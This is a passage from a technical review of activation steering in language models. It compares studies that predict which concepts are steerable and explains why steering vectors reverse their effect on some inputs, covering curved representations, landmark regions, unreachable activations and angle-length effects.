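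Braun's data on vector lengths allow a rough estimate of how closely the difference vectors align with the steering vector. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If the difference vectors in a dataset are about equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 (60 degrees) for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 (more than 75 degrees) for the least steerable. Even when steering works well, the steering vector only roughly matches each input's own difference vector.

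The correlation with the average effect may come partly from the lengths of the steering vectors. Braun added each vector at strength 1 without equalising the lengths, and when difference vectors disagree, their average is shorter and affects the model less. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly reports that some sources of training examples gave longer vectors and stronger average effects, but that much of the difference in effect disappeared when the vectors had equal lengths. The share of reversed inputs is a better test, because shortening a vector does not change the sign of its effect as long as the effect is roughly proportional to strength.

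Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single line approximates a behaviour poorly, and that such behaviours need more flexible methods. But agreement would also be low if every difference vector contained the same behaviour vector plus larger, unrelated differences. For example, agreement would be 0.25 if the unrelated part were nearly four times as long as the shared part. A single direction would still represent the behaviour, and averaging over enough pairs would recover it.

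Braun's experiment with training prompts also suggests that agreement does not by itself cause reliable steering. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts increased agreement, but no type of prompt clearly outperformed the others, and 29 to 43% of test inputs were still reversed. This may be because an instruction shared by all the positive prompts adds the same component to every difference vector, whether or not that component helps steering. Braun used the original prompt format for all the tests, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format.

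He also trained linear classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset. The classifiers separated the two groups almost completely, even for less steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence that the behaviours have good directions, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

### A study that found no correlation

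Gao and colleagues cite a study with a different result as evidence that separability does not predict steering outcomes. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of public figures. The correlation between their measure of separation and steering success was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive correlation between these two measures.

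Those quantities differ from Braun's:

| | Braun | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | directional agreement, and separation relative to spread | size of the difference between positive and negative examples |
| Success | change in the gap between two answer scores, and share of reversed inputs | GPT-4.1's rating of how strongly the written answer shows the behaviour |
| Result | significant correlations | no significant correlation |

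The size of the difference does not show how much the two groups overlap. In the d′ example above, the means were 2 apart in both cases, but d′ was 4 in one and 1 in the other. It is also unclear which difference Bas and Novak used, because they first describe it as the difference between average activations and then as a difference in "trait expression" between the examples used to build the vector.

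Their measure of success is the rating after steering, not the increase that steering caused. A behaviour that goes from 80 to 85 therefore counts as more successful than one that goes from 10 to 60. Stronger steering raised the ratings up to a point, then lowered them as the text became less coherent. If the averages include strengths beyond that point, a longer vector could score worse because it damages the text at a lower strength.

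Bas and Novak's results by category are also hard to reconcile. They write that personality traits reached lower peak ratings than persona archetypes such as pirates, but elsewhere they report average steered ratings of 90.8 for the traits and 67.1 for the archetypes.

The two studies do not conflict directly, because Bas and Novak did not test agreement or d′. They give some evidence against choosing behaviours by the size of the difference, and they found that larger training sets gave smaller differences but better steering. This makes sense because an average over a few pairs still contains many unrelated differences, which lengthen it without making it more accurate. Computing Braun's two measures for the same 50 behaviours would show whether his result extends to written answers.

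### Reading the answer at earlier layers

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used a predictor of steering success that requires no training, called the linear accessibility score. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an activation from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. The score is the share of prompts for which this produces the correct next token. For example, if the logit lens is correct for 30 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of" ("France"), the score is 0.30.

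To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 sets of prompts with consistent templates. Each set has two groups of about 22 prompts, one for each of two possible answers. He computed a difference-of-means vector between the two groups, added it to prompts from one group, and measured how much the probability of the other group's answer rose.

Across 24 of these sets, the highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in the five models he used. For continents, the score peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 8B. Concepts related to parity (odd or even) scored below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01. The correlation was still 0.84 among the 14 sets that scored above 0.1 in Llama 8B, so it was not due only to concepts with scores near zero.

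The score is high where the activation is already in a form the final step can use. A high score at an earlier layer suggests that steering there works much as it does at the last layer, where researchers can calculate the effect in advance. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's five broader sets of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, had scores of zero until layer 16, and steering worked only at late layers. The result may not extend to behaviours such as sycophancy, which no single token expresses.

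Billa's predictor also depends on the tasks being comparable. Across the broader sets, which differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant, so a researcher could not rely on the score to rank a mixed list of concepts.

Scores from one model predicted steering in another almost as well as the second model's own scores did. Gemma-2-2B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the steering effects in Llama 8B. This result, like the similar rankings that Tan and colleagues found, suggests that much of a concept's average steerability comes from the concept and its examples. If accidental overlap in one network determined steerability, we would expect separately trained networks to differ more. But overlap that reflects correlations in the training data could still be similar across networks.

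Billa also measured how strongly the later layers amplify a small random change, which relates to the idea that steering is fragile. He added random vectors with 1% of the activation's length and calculated

sensitivity = average of (change in output scores / length of the added vector)

He interprets high sensitivity as a sign that steering will have unpredictable effects. In the five broader sets, the rank correlation between sensitivity and the steering effect across layers ranged from −0.73 to −0.99. Steering was therefore weaker at the more sensitive layers, but this does not show that its effects varied more between inputs. The steering effect also grew with depth, so anything that falls with depth would correlate negatively with it. A test of his interpretation would compare how much the effects vary between inputs at layers of high and low sensitivity.

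### Separation in more models, and in synthetic data

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended Braun's approach to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured steerability with the same kind of slope that Tan and colleagues used. At each layer, they computed the predictors on one half of each dataset and steerability on the other half.

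Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = |steering vector|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

This measure counts the variance in every direction, whereas d′ counts it only along the steering vector. They also tested Braun's directional agreement and two measures of the shape of the activation clouds. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the positive and negative activations. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the difference vectors vary in.

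| Predictor | Correlation with steerability across the six models |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Pooled over all models, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, and also when they instead removed the average differences between layers. These results, from newer models, support Braun's finding.

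The length problem applies here too, because the ratio contains the steering vector's squared length and a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai partly addressed this by testing the numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets. The full ratio did better in most models. Steering with vectors of equal length would be a more direct check.

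To find out why separation predicts steerability, they created artificial activations with known concept directions. Each activation contained a target concept and 20 to 120 active background concepts, drawn from a set with up to 100 times as many directions as dimensions. The target was stronger on average in positive examples than in negative ones, and nothing else differed systematically. They computed a steering vector from 400 pairs and measured "feature recovery", the cosine between that vector and the true target direction.

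Across 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with feature recovery, −0.33 with the number of active background concepts, and −0.01 with the largest overlap allowed between directions. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that separation predicts steerability because it reflects how accurately the steering vector recovers the concept's direction, rather than how much the directions overlap.

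In this setup, the relation between separation and recovery follows almost directly from averaging. Let Δ be the difference in the target's average strength, T the total variance in the bottom of the ratio, and n the number of pairs. If the background concepts are independent within each pair, averaging shrinks their contribution to a squared length of about T/n. Ignoring smaller effects, we get

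|steering vector|² ≈ Δ² + T/n

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ Δ²/T + 1/n

recovery² ≈ Δ² / (Δ² + T/n) = 1 − 1/(n × signal-to-noise ratio)

With 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.005 gives a recovery of about 0.71, and a ratio of 0.01 gives about 0.87. The high correlation would therefore appear even if all the directions were orthogonal.

The setup also leaves out the problem Gao and colleagues describe, in which other concepts change along with the target. Suppose politeness has the direction (1, 0) and formality (0, 1), and every polite example is also more formal. If both change by 1, the steering vector is (1, 1), and its cosine with politeness is 0.71 however many pairs we average. If formality changes by 2 instead, the vector becomes (1, 2). The signal-to-noise ratio rises if the variances stay the same, but the cosine falls to 0.45. Examples with a high ratio therefore differ consistently, but they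 may differ in more than the target.

The synthetic test also cannot show whether overlap affects the outcome of steering, because Bhattarai and Alhanai did not steer anything in it. The lack of a correlation with overlap is hard to interpret for a second reason, which is that some of the listed settings are impossible. One has 512 dimensions, at least 5,120 directions and a largest cosine of 0.04, but by the Welch bound the largest cosine must be at least 0.042, so the actual overlap in those runs must have exceeded the stated limit.

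### Predicting averages and predicting single inputs

Researchers can thus partly predict a concept's average steering effect, at least when the tasks are similar. That average also depends on steering strength. When Pinto compared steering in an agent setting with steering in chat, the ratio of the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 as strength changed. In all five cases that Pinto could score this way, whether steering worked better in the agent setting or in chat depended on the strength.

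Even a good prediction of the average effect can leave the effect on a single input almost undetermined. Suppose the effects on different inputs follow a bell curve. If the average effect equals the standard deviation, the effect is reversed on 16% of inputs. This share falls to 3% if the average is 1.88 times the standard deviation and rises to 50% if the average is zero. Braun found these same extremes, 3% and 50%. With 500 test inputs, the typical error in the measured average is only about 4% of the standard deviation, so researchers can measure the average precisely even when the effect on one input is almost as likely to be negative as positive.

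Gao and colleagues' near-zero correlation for pairs of inputs is therefore compatible with the strong correlations for whole datasets. But the contrast between averages and single inputs isn't specific evidence for hidden mixes of concepts, because it would appear under any theory in which the effect of steering varies between inputs.

Measurement noise probably does not explain the reversed effects in the multiple-choice studies. Tan and colleagues and Braun read the answer scores directly from the model, without sampling text or using another model to judge it, so repeating the calculation on the same input should give practically the same result. The variation must come from the inputs, possibly from visible features such as the answer letter, which explained much of the variation in some datasets. The two clusters of slopes also look more like the effect of a factor with two values, such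 as the letter, than of many small independent influences.

Braun found that steering vectors trained with different types of prompt tended to work on the same datasets but often on different inputs. For some pairs of prompt types, the correlation across inputs was negative. The reversed inputs are therefore not simply inputs that resist steering, which fits Gao and colleagues' view that the outcome depends on how a particular steering vector deviates from a particular input's axis.

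This finding also fits the simpler account for the loss maps, in which the effect of a small push depends on the input's gradient. Two steering vectors that point in different directions can have positive dot products with the gradients of different sets of inputs, whether or not concepts overlap. That would not be surprising here, because Braun's vectors for the same behaviour had average cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between prompt types.

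Researchers would need to show that hidden mixes of concepts explain variation that visible and measurable properties do not before favouring them as an explanation. They could first predict each input's response from the answer letter, the original activation and the gradient. They could then estimate the mix of concepts from separate measurements and check whether adding it improves predictions on new inputs. If it did not, the mix would not be needed to explain the reversed effects.

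## Explanations of unpredictable steering that do not rest on overlap

The effect of steering could vary from input to input even if no two concept directions overlapped. A concept might lie on a curve or in a region instead of along a line. Steering might push activations into states that the model never otherwise reaches, or the same added vector might change the direction of some activations more than others.

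### Concepts on a curve

If a network places the values of a concept on a curve, the direction from one value to the next changes along the curve. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder components with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the days of the week in calendar order around a circle.

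Mistral 7B also uses the circle. It correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer changed with the angle.

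A steering vector can have the reverse of its usual effect, without any overlap, when a concept's values lie on a circle. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), an angle of 154 degrees. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives about (−1.28, 1.22), an angle of 136 degrees, which is back towards Wednesday.

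The seven steps from one day to the next add up to zero, so averaging them gives a difference-of-means vector of zero for "one day later". This is an extreme case of Braun's conclusion that steering is unreliable when a single line approximates a behaviour poorly. But anyone who knows the circle and the input's position on it can calculate the effects of steering.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered along such curves instead of across them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and built a path for each task in three steps:

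1. Reduce the layer 28 activations to their 64 main dimensions.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one centre per day, month, letter or age.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the centres in order.

They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve between two centres, and did the same along the straight line between them. To judge the results, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs:

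| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from each day to the next, while steering along the straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring days, an effect Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In the weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the same team, straight-line steering also led the model to predict tokens that are not days.

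If the days of the week lay on a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, so the angle alone would not explain the jumps. The midpoint of that line, however, would be only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. The jumps must come from this loss of distance from the centre, or from bends in the curve that a flat circle leaves out.

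Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the path they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did. Steering along a fitted surface also worked better than steering in a straight line for a grid of words that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small video model of a car in a valley.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering is unreliable because it assumes a flat geometry. Their experiments do not test whether this explains the reversed effects that Tan and Braun found on single inputs. The straight and curved paths start and end at the same two centres, so the methods differ only at the points in between. Both methods also overwrite the activation instead of adding to it, which removes differences between inputs at that position, and the reported paths are averages over 16 prompts.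 The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, which have no obvious order to fit a curve through.

### A ring or seven separate states

The points between the days on the curve may not represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 2, so that many more layers could act on the change. As they moved around the ring in equal steps, the output changed very little near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked, gave a smoother response.

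Engels and colleagues reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, as if the ring encoded continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same length off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

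In these results, steering is fragile between the days, where a small difference in the starting activation can change the outcome. However, part of the step pattern came from the scores of the weekday tokens. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

Gupta and colleagues also took thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. From one excerpt to another, the seven activations shifted together and largely kept their arrangement. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should therefore be similar in most texts, which should help prediction.

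To distinguish curvature from hidden mixes of concepts, researchers could add the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to many sentences that mention Monday. If curvature were the only cause, the effects should be similar, because all the sentences start from the same place on the ring. If the effects varied widely, the variation would need another explanation.

### Regions and landmarks

A concept might also be a place in activation space instead of a direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for DINOv2, an image model. Under its Minkowski representation hypothesis, the model has groups of landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. An activation is the sum of a few weighted averages, each taken over the landmarks of one group. The weights in each average are never negative and add up to 1, so the possible averages of three landmarks fill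 a triangle. The set of all sums of one point from each such region is called a Minkowski sum.

Suppose the animal landmarks are cat at (0, 0), dog at (0, 1) and rabbit at (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the dog gives the rabbit. Adding it to the cat gives (1, −1), which lies outside the triangle formed by the landmarks. Adding it twice to the dog overshoots the rabbit. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend moving each activation towards the target landmark and stopping there. They suggest that overshooting helps explain why the effect of steering often levels off or reverses at high strength.

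Their evidence begins with a sparse autoencoder that has 32,000 components for 768 dimensions. Some of its directions overlapped more than random directions would, which they take as a sign that the model does more than pack in nearly orthogonal directions. They then ran three preliminary tests on photographs:

- Straight lines between activations left the area where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it.
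- About ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activations at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did.
- The landmarks' weights showed a block pattern, as we would expect if landmarks work in groups.

A Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The straight-line result therefore fits the hypothesis only if real activations fill a small part of the sum, for instance because each activation uses only a few groups. Paths through neighbouring activations also stay close to real activations by construction.

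Fel and colleagues also prove that attention, the part of each layer that combines information across positions, produces sums of this form. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the heads' outputs. But the model computes new vectors for each image, so the proof does not show that all images share the same landmarks. They call the proposal a working hypothesis. It may suit DINOv2 better than language models, because DINOv2 is trained to represent each image patch as a mixture of prototypes.

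Under this hypothesis, the regions that produced a shape cannot be identified from the shape alone. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, but also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest that attention weights and the outputs of single heads could resolve it. As with mixes of concepts, this ambiguity does not by itself make steering unpredictable.

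If landmarks explain why steering fails, an input's distance from the target landmark should predict the steering strength at which the effect peaks. Researchers could measure that distance before steering. Under the cylindrical account, inputs at the same distance could still respond differently because their mixes differ.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always creates activations that no prompt could produce. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. The function from prompts to activations cannot do this, because prompts form a countable set (we could number them one by one) and the points of activation space do not. The proof that steered activations fall into the gaps takes four steps:

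1. Take two prompts, steer the model on one of them, and calculate the squared distance between the steered activation and an ordinary activation from the other.
2. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, this distance is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that has probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct parameters for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case.
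4. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability of a match is still zero when we consider all of them.

The result covers random steering vectors and difference-of-means vectors. Earlier work extends the argument from randomly initialised models to trained ones. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one position, but the match would almost surely fail at the next position.

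The theorem concerns exact equality and gives no minimum distance. Suppose prompts could produce only multiples of 0.001. Adding a random number to one of these would almost surely not give another multiple, but the result would be within 0.0005 of one. Later layers might treat the two values almost identically.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models, using an algorithm that tries every token at each position in turn. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Even at high steering strengths, the closest tokens were usually those of the original prompt, as we would expect if the steered activation is still closer to its starting point than to other inputs. The search could not cover every possible prompt, and they leave approximate matches to future work.

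An activation that no prompt can produce does not necessarily cause erratic behaviour. The theorem applies equally to a steering vector that works on every input and to one that fails on half of them, so it cannot explain why one is less reliable. Steering along a fitted curve is a clearer counterexample. Wurgaft and colleagues found that outputs changed smoothly along the curve, even though prompts can produce at most a negligible share of its uncountably many points.

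Distance from ordinary activations might still make steering unpredictable, since later layers were not trained on distant states. If so, effects should vary more as that distance grows, whatever the direction of the push. The cylindrical account predicts that direction matters even at a fixed distance.

### Adding a vector changes both angle and length

The same addition can turn one activation a lot and another hardly at all. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate the two effects. Let r be the length of an activation and c its cosine with the steering direction, which has length 1. After adding α times that direction, the new cosine is

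(rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

For α = 5, this gives:

| Length before | Cosine before | Cosine after | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 10 | 0 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 12° |
| 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 6° |

The angle matters because most language models normalise activations. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a step such as RMSNorm divides the activation by a measure of its length, so the block responds to direction and not to length. According to *Angular Steering* (2025), the right strength for an added vector therefore depends heavily on the typical length of activations at each layer. *Selective Steering* (2026) lists unpredictable variation in steering strength across layers and prompts as one consequence of distorted lengths.

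Normalisation can even reverse the effect of a slightly inaccurate steering vector. Suppose the target's direction is (1, 0), the activation is (10, 0), and we add 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation's component along the target's direction rises from 10 to 13. But the new activation, (13, 4), no longer points exactly along that direction, so its cosine with the target falls from 1 to 0.96. A block that receives only the activation's direction therefore gets a weaker target signal than before. Adding a positive multiple of the target's exact direction never lowers the cosine.

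Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of steering on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Information about these concepts was mostly in the direction of the activations, since linear probes given only the direction were about as accurate as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

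The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. When every activation was turned to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, making it 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Scores for the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

One proposed explanation is that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the target concept. This cannot be the whole explanation in a model that normalises before every block, because the next block receives the same direction whatever the activation's length. Length matters when the block adds its output to the activation, because the same output changes the direction of a longer activation less.

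This account is easy to test, because researchers can measure length and cosine before steering. They could compare inputs that match on both, or choose the strength separately for each token so that every activation reaches the same cosine. Aparin and Gaintseva used the second method, but their main results are averages and do not show whether fewer inputs responded in the wrong direction. Differences in the length of the original activations may also have contributed to Gao and colleagues' near-zero correlation for pairs of inputs.

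### Compatibility with overlap

All four explanations are compatible with overlap. Engels and colleagues replace single directions with small subspaces, such as the plane containing the circle of weekdays, but still expect a model to store far more subspaces than it has dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another. Fel and colleagues likewise assume many more landmarks than dimensions. The theorem on unreachable activations does not depend on how a model arranges its concepts. Turning an activation towards one concept also changes its cosine with any overlapping concept, so controlling the angle does not remove side effects.

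The explanations differ on whether a better intervention would make steering predictable. If the cause is curvature, overshooting or uneven turning, it should, because the right push depends on something researchers can measure or estimate for the input: its position on the curve, its distance from a landmark, or its length and angle. Mishra and colleagues' theorem provides no such remedy, because it applies to both reliable and unreliable steering. On the cylindrical account, a push exactly along an input's own axis should also have a predictable effect, but the effect of any other push would still depend on a hidden mix.

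Researchers could test these predictions on the datasets where steering reversed the intended effect on about half the inputs. They could first give every activation the same cosine with the steering vector, then replace the fixed vector with a path or landmark fitted to the behaviour, and count the reversed inputs after each change. A large drop after either change would support the explanation it tests. If reversals remained after both changes, hidden mixes would become a more plausible explanation.
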